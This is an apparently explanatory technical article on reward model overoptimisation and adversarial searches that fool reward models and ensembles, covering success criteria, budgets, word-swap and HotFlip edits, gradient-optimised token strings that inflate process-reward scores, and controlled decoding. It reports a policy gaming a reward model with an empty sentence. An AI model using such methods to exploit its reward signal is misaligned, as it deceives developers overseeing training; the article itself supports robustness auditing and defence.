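# Adversarial search for inputs that fool reward model ensembles

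## Reward models, ensembles and why optimisation finds their errors

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Training a language model takes many judgements, and human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them and use its scores in place of further human judgements. They can use the scores to train a language model or to rank its finished answers. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, it gives some bad responses high scores. Such a response is called an exploit, and an adversarial search is a systematic attempt to find exploits. One common defence is an ensemble, which uses a fixed rule to combine the scores of several reward models, called members, into one score. Developers hope that a response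 that fools one member will not fool the rest.

### Learning a score from pairs

The usual training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one an annotator preferred. Developers usually fit these data with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. For a prompt x, responses A and B and a reward model r:

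P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small on average over the data:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose A scores 2 points above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.12, or about 2.13, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a confident correct prediction. The loss covers only the pairs in the data, so it doesn't directly constrain the score of a response unlike any that the annotators compared.

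The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference. This is harmless with a single reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that it undermines some ways of combining several models. For example, the lowest score is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary zero. They added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead rescaled every reward model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anyone auditing an ensemble that uses the minimum score should check for such a step.

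### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. A language model, here called the policy, writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the policy itself to produce responses with higher scores, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With π for the policy under training and π₀ for the starting model, the objective is to maximise

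average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the original one, and β sets how strongly training penalises this movement. The training code subtracts β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from the score of each response y, which lowers the reward for responses that the trained policy is much more likely to produce than the starting model was. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

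Both procedures select for errors in the scorer, even if everybody involved wants only good answers. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest score favours both high quality and large positive errors, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the simplest case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of an above-average score that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is error.

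Choosing from more candidates makes this overestimation worse, though slowly. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when a system picks the best of K candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most √(2v log K) plus a constant that depends on the prompt, where v bounds the spread of the scorer's error. With v = 1, the square-root term is 1.7 for 4 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. The result assumes that extreme errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which is optimistic for a neural network scoring unusual text.

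RLHF can go further than best-of-n because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already shifted. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with log n under best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning without a penalty. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how strong optimisation pushes the policy into kinds of output that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

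### Overoptimisation and the gold-model design

Overoptimisation occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

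The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve fitted R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection lowers it. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

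The decline also shows that independent noise does not fully explain the proxy's errors. If the proxy's score were quality plus well-behaved noise, gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall. Because it did fall, some responses must have errors that grow faster than their quality as the search goes on, and these are the errors that concern an auditor.

The KL penalty is of limited help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models and wrong labels on 25% of the pairs, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a single reward model, a large enough penalty removed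 overoptimisation but considerably reduced final quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a newer version of the experiment to measure how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n up to 8,192. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They tested selection and reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

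The gold model in all of these studies is itself a reward model with errors, so a response that fools both it and the proxy wrongly counts as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they judged the same policies with two different models. They found more overoptimisation with a prompted language model that had never seen the preference data than with a large reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones.

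### Ensembles and how to combine their scores

An ensemble can help only if its members make different mistakes, so the way they are made to differ matters. Changing only the random seed of the final training stage takes the least compute. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, with seeds that altered the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with standard deviations of about one percentage point. Yet on two of the three tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.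 Reward models that shared a pretraining run gave inflated scores to each other's top-ranked answers.

A designer can also build the ensemble from different base models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the averaged verdicts of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, but the other three were unrelated, frozen models, and they did not prevent the decline.

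The arithmetic of shared error explains why. If J members have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of their mean error as

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five members with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single member's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths, and adding more members cannot bring it below half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more encouraging result, a rate at which averaging reduces reward hacking, but it treats the members as independent draws from one distribution of training runs. If every run learns the same mistake from the same data, that mistake is part of the distribution's average, so adding more members does not remove it.

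Three rules for combining scores, called aggregation rules, are standard. The mean is the sum of the k members' scores divided by k. The minimum, or worst-case rule, takes the lowest score. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean, where disagreement is the spread of the members' scores for the same response. Coste and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, and Eisenstein and colleagues by the standard deviation. The table shows the rules applied to two invented responses. Five members give the first response scores of 2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −0.9, and all five give the second 1.2.

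| Rule | Formula | First response | Second response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | m = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₖ) | −0.90 | 1.20 |
| Mean less variance, λ = 0.5 | m − λ · average of (rᵢ − m)² | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Mean less standard deviation | m − √(average of (rᵢ − m)²) | 0.24 | 1.20 |

The first response wins under the mean, but a low score from a single member is enough to make it lose under the other rules. If all five members had wrongly given the first response 2.0, it would have won under every rule.

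### Searching on purpose

Ordinary training finds exploits as a by-product. The policy starts out producing fluent text, is penalised for drifting away from it, and learns whatever raises the score, much of which is real improvement. A deliberate search looks for responses with a high score and low quality, and it may drop the penalty, edit text directly or use the reward model's gradients. It can succeed far more often. In a gold-model experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model for three times the duration that gave the best results, and its responses met their basic criterion for a successful attack 7.6% of the time on test prompts. A policy they trained specifically to attack the same kind of reward model succeeded every time.

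*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists adversarial inputs as one potential source of reward gaming but has a reservation about searching for them, because an agent acting in an environment can give its reward model only inputs it can bring about. This limit applies less to language models, where the policy writes the text that the reward model scores. For that reason, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the policy in RLHF as an adversary. Still, a deliberate search can find garbled text that no sensible training run would reach, and such an exploit is less useful to an auditor for predicting what training will do.

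Searching is still useful for two reasons: it can measure robustness before training begins, and it can produce training material. According to Bukharin and colleagues, the only reliable measure of robustness until then was to run RLHF and see how long the policy took to go wrong, which requires expensive human evaluation and can miss small failures. A search can be done earlier, but one that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it was thorough, because Tamber and colleagues found that reward models and other text scorers can look misleadingly robust against weak attacks. When a search does find an exploit, pairing it with a decent response to the same prompt gives a new preference pair from a region where the original data provided little information.

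The idea is older than RLHF for language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which normally stays fixed while the system probes it. They proposed "adversarial reward functions", in which a reward agent would search for situations that the learning system rates highly and a human rates poorly. They added that this agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checked. They also proposed combining several rewards by taking their average or minimum, but warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of them together. Bukharin and colleagues note that Amodei and colleagues did not build the adversarial version. The human labels it needs would be costly. Bukharin and colleagues instead used a second reward model in place of the human,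 and took a large disagreement between the two models as a sign that the response was bad.

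## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The target is the reward model that a search tries to fool. A high score from the target doesn't make a response an exploit, because the response may be good. For example, the policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained for too long often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Evidence that a response is bad has to come from outside the target: another model, a human rater, an existing label, or the fact that the text is unreadable. Studies differ in the evidence they accept and in how high the score has to be, so a 90% success rate can mean quite different things in different papers.

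### The criteria in use

Bukharin and colleagues, who call their attack method Adv-RM, use two tests. The standard test needs a pair of responses to one prompt x. With r for the target, g for the gold reward, y for the attack and y′ for the other response, the attack succeeds if

r(x, y) > r(x, y′) while g(x, y) < g(x, y′)

In other words, the target and the gold reward put the pair in opposite orders. As Bukharin and colleagues point out, this can happen by chance when the two responses are similar, because a tiny difference in either score then settles the order. For experiments with a gold model they therefore added a strict test:

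z_r(y) > 0 and z_g(y) < −1.96

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average, here the average for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. An attack must score above average on the target and far below average on the gold reward. The paper describes the second condition as the bottom 5% of scores, but if the scores are normally distributed, only 2.5% lie that far below the average (5% counts both tails). The choice of test matters a great deal for weak attacks. TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, passed the standard test on 18.8% of test prompts and the strict test on none.

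Tamber and colleagues use benchmark prompts that each come with one chosen and three rejected responses. The attacker edits a rejected response and succeeds if it outscores the chosen one. To ensure that every success results from the edits, they first remove every prompt on which any evaluated model already ranks a rejected response above the chosen one, then sample 100 of the rest. The success rates therefore leave out the prompts on which the models were weakest to begin with.

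This test needs no new judgements, because it assumes that the rejected response is still the worse one after editing. That assumption is safe for scrambled characters but less safe for fluent word swaps. In one example, the rejected response explains how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 word swaps, its last steps include a garbled statement that generating racist content is illegal and not allowed. The earlier steps are intact, so the response should still be rejected, but it is closer to a refusal and may deserve part of its higher score.

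Tamber and colleagues use a looser test for inserted text. They put an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and count any rise in score as a successful attack. An ordinary reward model failed this test only 2.33% of the time, compared with more than 93% for each of the editing attacks. The gap doesn't show that insertion is less dangerous, because the 2.33% is an average over randomly drawn sentences, with no search for ones that raise the score.

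In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a policy to produce meaningless text, using a method they call the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA). A response succeeds if the target reward model scores it above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They use no independent judge to confirm that the response is worse, relying instead on its being obvious gibberish. This is convincing for the examples they print, but the criterion wouldn't work for readable text, because a readable response that outscores GPT-5's might actually be better. As a control, they also tested random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which beat the GPT-5 answer 0% of the time on one target and 1% on another. The targets therefore don't reward nonsense in general, and the high success rates are due to the particular text the search found.

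In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present REFORM, which requires that a response clearly belong to one class, preferred or non-preferred, and that the target's score contradict that class. Both a bad variant that outscores the chosen response and a good variant that scores below the rejected one count as errors. Only the first is an exploit, though the second would also mislead training. A response's class depends on whether it was written by a policy that follows the preference data or one that follows the same data with the labels flipped. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 then check the class by comparing how harmful the new response and the original are.

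Their flip rate counts every contradictory score, regardless of how the two judges rated the response's class, and they report the judges' ratings separately. These two averages aren't enough to calculate how many responses meet both conditions. If 80% of responses had the right class and 60% flipped the score, the share that did both could be anything from 40% to 60%.

### One response under every test

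In an example with invented numbers, a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. An attacker has edited the rejected response so that it gives correct advice once and then repeats it for three paragraphs. The target gives the edited response 3.0, the chosen response 2.7, the GPT-5 answer 4.1 and one ordinary answer from the starting model 2.4. Its average over many such ordinary answers is 2.0. The gold reward is −0.5 for the edited response and 0.6 for the ordinary answer, and it averages 0.5 over the starting model's answers, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Two language-model judges disagree about whether the edited response is bad.

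| Test | Condition on the target's score | Evidence that the response is bad | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bukharin and colleagues, standard | Above the paired answer | Gold reward orders the pair the other way | Success: 3.0 > 2.4 and −0.5 < 0.6 |
| Bukharin and colleagues, strict | Above the starting model's average | Gold reward over 1.96 standard deviations below average | Failure: only 1.25 below |
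| Tamber and colleagues | Above the chosen response | Label of the unedited response | Success: 3.0 > 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Above the GPT-5 answer | Text is gibberish | Failure: 3.0 < 4.1, and the text is readable |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Above the chosen response | Class is unambiguous | Failure: 3.0 > 2.7, but the judges disagree |

The most informative condition on the score depends on how the developer will use the reward model. Common reinforcement learning algorithms make a response more likely whenever it scores above the average of the other responses sampled for that prompt, so that average is a sensible threshold for them. Best-of-n selection needs a higher threshold. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 ordinary answers lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so an exploit that only just beats the average would rarely be selected.

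The strict test's condition on quality also has a drawback, because it depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. When the answers are all about equally good, a slightly worse response can fall 1.96 standard deviations below the average, but when they vary widely, even a very poor response may not fall that far.

### Where the gold reward comes from

A simulated gold model costs the least per judgement. Bukharin and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' design, with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model, which can score as many responses as the experiment needs. The strict test depends on this because it uses gold scores for a whole sample of ordinary answers as well as for the attack. When people or language models did the judging, Bukharin and colleagues applied only the standard test.

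A bad response may fool both the target and the gold model, because the target was trained on the gold model's labels. The experiment then records a failed attack, so the success rate understates the problem. The gold model can also give a good response a low score, which makes that response look like an exploit.

Human raters come closest to the standard that the reward model is meant to represent, but every new attack needs new labels, so samples are small. Bukharin and colleagues used 50 samples per method and four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each response. At that sample size, a measured success rate of 20% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 31%. Human raters can also make the same errors as the target model, which learned from human preferences. Zhang and colleagues note that a longer and more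 flattering answer may seem more thorough even to a careful reader. Human judgement is most dependable on gibberish and least dependable on persuasive but wrong answers.

Language-model judges fall between the two in cost and can cover more prompts. Many of them favour whichever response comes first (or second), so Bukharin and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and recorded a preference only if it was the same both times. A judge that always picks the first response then registers no preference, which lowers the measured success rate. Bukharin and colleagues also warn that the judges may be fooled. Judges can also disagree with people. When Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward was the target, human raters confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks, while the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. One possible reason is that the judge and the target belong to the same model family. Pathmanathan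 and Huang used judges from two developers to reduce the bias of any one model.

An auditor can combine the sources by having a model judge every response and people check a random sample of its verdicts. The sample should include attacks that the judge recorded as failures, because a real exploit that fools the judge is recorded as a failure.

### How the search budget changes the rate

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target. Tamber and colleagues show this in an appendix with a search that makes crude edits, such as deleting characters or swapping words. At each step, the search makes several variants of its best texts so far (the "beams"), scores them all and keeps the best. They ran it at two budgets against an ordinary model and one they had trained to resist such edits. Both models were retrievers, which score documents for relevance to a query, so the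 exact figures may not carry over to reward models.

| Budget | Candidates scored, at most | Ordinary model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 steps, 8 beams, 8 variants each | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 512 steps, 16 beams, 16 variants each | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Training helped, but a reader who saw only the first row would badly overestimate how much. At the small budget, training seems to have removed most of the weakness. With 16 times as many candidates, however, the attack succeeds against the trained model more often than the small-budget search did against the untrained one.

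Training is another form of budget. Before training, 9 of the 800 responses from Zhang and colleagues' attacker beat the GPT-5 reference, and by the end all 800 did, with the same target, prompts and criterion. A larger budget can also change the kind of failure a search finds. Pathmanathan and Huang let their search choose among the five most likely next tokens at each position. When it could choose among ten or more, it found more bad responses that the target scored too highly, but they were less readable.

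The number of attempts per prompt matters in the same way. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 92.9% of individual responses succeeded, and at least one of eight succeeded on 94% of prompts. The two rates can be much further apart. If each response had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of eight would still succeed on about 94% of prompts. How the attacker chooses among attempts also needs stating. Adv-RM makes four per prompt and keeps the one on which two reward models disagree most, which is fair as long as neither is the gold model. Choosing by gold reward would let the attacker select attempts with the same score used to judge success.

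### Counting edits

When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate can no longer distinguish a weak target from a stronger one. Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models by replacing words with plausible alternatives from a language model. The success rate was 99.3% against an ordinary reward model and 97.0% against one trained on a combination of defences, but the average number of edits rose from 48.6 to 83.1, so the defended model was considerably harder to attack.

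These averages include failed attacks, which Tamber and colleagues logged as 512 steps, the maximum. Without the failures, the average is about 45 edits per success against the ordinary model and 70 against the trained one, which is still an increase of more than half. Removing failures makes a much larger difference for crude edits against the same trained model, where 37.3% of attacks failed. Those failures contribute 191 of the reported average of 276 steps, and a higher maximum would have raised the average further. The median is a better measure when more than half of the attacks succeed, because it then doesn't depend on the maximum. Reporting the success rate at several budgets is better still, because it shows how quickly attacks succeed and whether the success rate levels off.

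### What a report of an attack should state

- The target, and whether the attacker saw only its scores or also its gradients.
- The exact success criterion, including the evidence that a response is bad.
- The source of the gold reward, and any training data or base model it has in common with the target.
- What the rate counts (responses or prompts), how many attempts each prompt got, how the attacker chose among them, and which prompts the researchers removed beforehand.
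- The search budget, with success rates for at least two budgets.
- The number of edits or queries per success, and how failed attempts enter the average.
- The rate for a control, such as random text or unedited responses.
- A random sample of the successful responses, so that readers can check that they are bad.

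## Searching by editing text or steering its generation

The simplest searches for exploits don't train an attacker. Some change an existing response a little at a time and keep the changes that raise the target's score. Others let a language model write a new response and use the target to choose among the likely next words. Several of these methods need only the target's scores. The rest also need its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. An attacker can calculate gradients only with a copy of the target's weights.

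### Beam search over small edits

Tamber and colleagues tried three kinds of edit with the same search procedure. Random edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. Masked-model swaps replace a word with one suggested by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, so the replacement usually fits the words around it. HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses the target's gradients to decide which token to replace and with what.

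HotFlip relies on the fact that a language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position i. Replacing token a at that position with token b then changes the score by approximately

(e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. One gradient calculation provides this estimate for every possible swap. For a response of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 38 million swaps. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and a different token can be a large one, so the search uses the formula to propose swaps and then runs the target to get their real scores.

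A typical step starts with 16 versions of the response, called beams. The search makes 16 variants of each by adding one more edit, and the target scores all 256 candidates. The search then keeps the best 16 texts, at most eight of which may come from the previous step. The best version so far can therefore survive, but the search can also escape dead ends because it keeps at least eight new texts, even if they score lower than the ones they replace. It stops when a version outscores the chosen response, or after 512 steps.

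The ordinary target was a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on two public preference datasets. Each method had 300 attempts, from 100 prompts with three rejected responses each. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures and excludes failed attempts.

| Edit | Access to the target | Success rate | Average steps | Average steps per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
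| Random characters and words | Scores | 93.3% | 97.9 | 68 |
| HotFlip | Scores and gradients | 95.3% | 93.8 | 73 |
| Masked-model swaps | Scores | 99.3% | 48.6 | 45 |

Masked-model swaps failed only twice in 300 attempts and needed the fewest steps. Random edits and HotFlip differed by only six attempts, too few to rank them. HotFlip's use of gradients helped much more against document retrievers, where it averaged 16 steps, compared with 34 for masked-model swaps and 63 for random edits.

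Tamber and colleagues don't explain why the order changes for reward models. These models may give fluent text higher scores, and masked-model swaps mostly preserve fluency. Some swaps may also improve the response, like the ones that moved the guide to a racial slur generator closer to a refusal. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody judged the edited responses again.

The ordinary model might simply have been easy to fool, so Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. As far as they know, its developers did no adversarial training.

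| Size | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The 3-billion-parameter model started from the same Llama model as the ordinary target, so its much larger training set is a plausible reason for its lower rates, although other parts of the training may also have differed. The 8-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than the 3-billion one with every kind of edit, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a result for one model holds for a larger one in the same family.

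### Edits made without a search

Tamber and colleagues tested sentence insertion, which doesn't use the target's score to choose the edit. They drew unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages, then either placed a sentence at the start, middle or end of the chosen response or had a language model blend it in. Each approach used 100 sentences, so every response had 200 altered versions. The ordinary reward model scored the altered version higher in 2.33% of cases, and the Skywork models did so in 0.46% to 2.01%.

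An attacker who could try all 200 versions of a response and keep the best would do better than the 2.33% rate suggests. That rate means an average of 4.7 successes per response. The published average doesn't show whether the successes are spread evenly, so that almost every response has at least one, or concentrated in a few responses, so that most have none. An auditor would also want to know the largest increase for each response.

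*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, by making prepared edits to worked mathematics solutions. Some edits should lower the score, such as adding a false assumption or pairing the solution with an unrelated question. Harmless edits, such as rewording, moved the average score by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

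The false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but only 0.15 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, so Skywork often missed the error. For unrelated questions, Tiwari and colleagues' discussion describes Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, but in their summary statistics the average score fell more for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

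### Why TextFooler failed where word swaps succeeded

Word swaps made with a masked language model succeeded in 99.3% of attempts against the ordinary reward model. TextFooler also swaps words, but it never passed Bukharin and colleagues' strict test. These results are compatible because the two experiments required the edits to achieve different things.

| | Masked-model swaps | TextFooler, strict test |
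| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting text | A rejected response | An ordinary answer from the starting model |
| Replacements | Words that fit the context | Synonyms |
| Task | Raise the target's score above that of the chosen response | Keep the target's score above average and push the gold reward 1.96 standard deviations below average |
| Candidates per response | Up to 131,072 | 50 or 100 (the paper gives both figures) |
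| Judgement of the edited text | None | Gold reward model |
| Success rate | 99.3% | 0% |

Tamber and colleagues' attack starts with a bad response and has to raise its score, whereas TextFooler starts with an ordinary answer, which probably already scores close to the target's average, and has to make it much worse without lowering the target's score. Synonyms are badly suited to that because they mostly preserve meaning. Bukharin and colleagues also kept the variants that most increased the target's score, which does nothing to lower the gold reward. The 0% result therefore shows that a few synonym swaps rarely ruin a good answer, but it provides little evidence about whether word swaps can raise the score of a bad one.

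Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such attacks usually fail against reward models because they weren't designed for preference pairs and because they were designed for weaker models such as BERT, a language model from 2018. Tamber and colleagues' results fit the first reason better, because word swaps that start from a rejected response defeat even a modern reward model with 8 billion parameters in 93.7% of attempts.

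StyleAdv, the other older method that Bukharin and colleagues tested, rewrites an answer in a different style. They used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite answers in Shakespearean English, biblical prose, journalistic prose, stream of consciousness and satire. None passed even the standard test. Similar answers sometimes pass it by chance, so a rate of exactly 0% is surprising. Perhaps both reward models gave the new styles such low scores that they agreed every time.

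Bukharin and colleagues also ran TextFooler against three widely used reward models. People and two language models then judged the results by the standard test.

| Target | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The choice of judge changes the result far more than the choice of target. This is probably because synonym swaps leave two nearly identical answers, so the outcome depends on how each judge handles close calls. A better test of word swaps would start from a clearly bad response, use a large search budget, and have a judge confirm that the edited version is still bad.

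### Optimising a string of tokens

A gradient-based search can also look for one string that raises the scores of many bad responses at once. Tiwari and colleagues did this with process reward models for mathematics. The Skywork models estimate, after each step, the chance that the solution will succeed, so a solution's score is that of its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so a solution's score is its lowest step score.

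They took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and searched for a string e that maximises

average of R(q, τ ⊕ e) − λ · Ω(e)

Here q is the question, τ is the flawed solution, ⊕ means adding the string, and R is the score of the whole solution. Gradients describe gradual changes, but a token is either present or absent, so the search gives each position in the string a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities gradually. Ω is their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. Over 1,000 updates, the weight λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, which pushes each position towards a single token.

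The string goes after the solution for the Skywork models, but between the question and the solution for Qwen. Qwen judges each step from the text up to that point, so a string placed after an error can't change how the model judges that error. Tiwari and colleagues then tested the strings on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used.

| Target | Solutions used in the search: no string → 100 tokens | Held-out solutions: no string → 100 tokens |
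| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model gave almost its maximum score to wrong solutions followed by the string, including solutions not used in the search. Longer strings worked much better. A single token raised the model's score on the eight training solutions to 0.289, and 50 tokens raised it to 0.576. The strings consist mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", so the model seems to reward text that looks like the conclusion of an argument. When Tiwari and colleagues stopped requiring real tokens, one freely chosen vector raised the score substantially. But such a vector can't appear in text, so this result is weak evidence of what a policy could write.

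The larger Skywork model's scores rose only slightly. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to its size, but the search may also have worked poorly against it. Although a longer string gives the attacker more freedom, the result with 100 tokens was slightly lower than the 0.352 reached with 50.

Qwen's score on the training solutions fell, so the attacker would have done better to add nothing. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that taking the minimum over steps protects Qwen, because a string that raises one step's score may lower another's. The experiment can't confirm this, since Qwen also differs from Skywork in its training objective and in where the string goes. Scoring Qwen by its last step, or Skywork by its lowest, would be a more direct test. The evidence is also limited, since each set has eight solutions and the settings list one random seed.

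This kind of search can miss exploits, so Tiwari and colleagues overstate its reach when they describe it as establishing worst-case bounds. In their paper, a policy trained against Qwen soon reached a score of 1.0 by writing one empty opening sentence and no mathematics. A search that can only add a string to a fixed solution could not have found that exploit.

### Steering a language model as it writes

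REFORM, from Pathmanathan and Huang, uses controlled decoding to build a response token by token. At each position, a language model proposes its five most likely next tokens. The target scores the unfinished response with each candidate added, and the search picks one using that score and the token's probability.

The target's training data contain only complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable. Ideally, the search would estimate the average final score over all possible continuations, but that would take far too much computation, so Pathmanathan and Huang use the score of the unfinished text instead. They acknowledge that this is imperfect in theory but cite earlier work in which it was good enough in practice.

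The method looks for errors in both directions. For false positives, which are exploits, the policy trained on flipped labels proposes the tokens, and the search chooses the token t that maximises

r(x, y + t) + α · log π⁻(t)

where y is the text so far, π⁻(t) is the probability that the flipped policy gives to t, and α sets the weight on fluency. For false negatives, good responses with low scores, the policy π trained on the original labels proposes the tokens, and the search, as the paper prints it, chooses the token that minimises

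r(x, y + t) + α · log π(t)

The fluency term in this second formula has the wrong sign. The logarithm of a token's probability becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely, so adding it to a score that the search minimises favours unlikely tokens. Adding it would be correct if the search maximised the score. Suppose α is 0.5 and two tokens would both give a score of 1.0, one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.05. The printed formula gives 0.74 for the likely token and −0.50 for the unlikely one, so the search picks the unlikely token. Subtracting the term gives 1.26 and 2.50, so the search picks the likely token, as Pathmanathan and Huang intended. The code may not have the same sign as the printed formula, so users of the method may want to check it.

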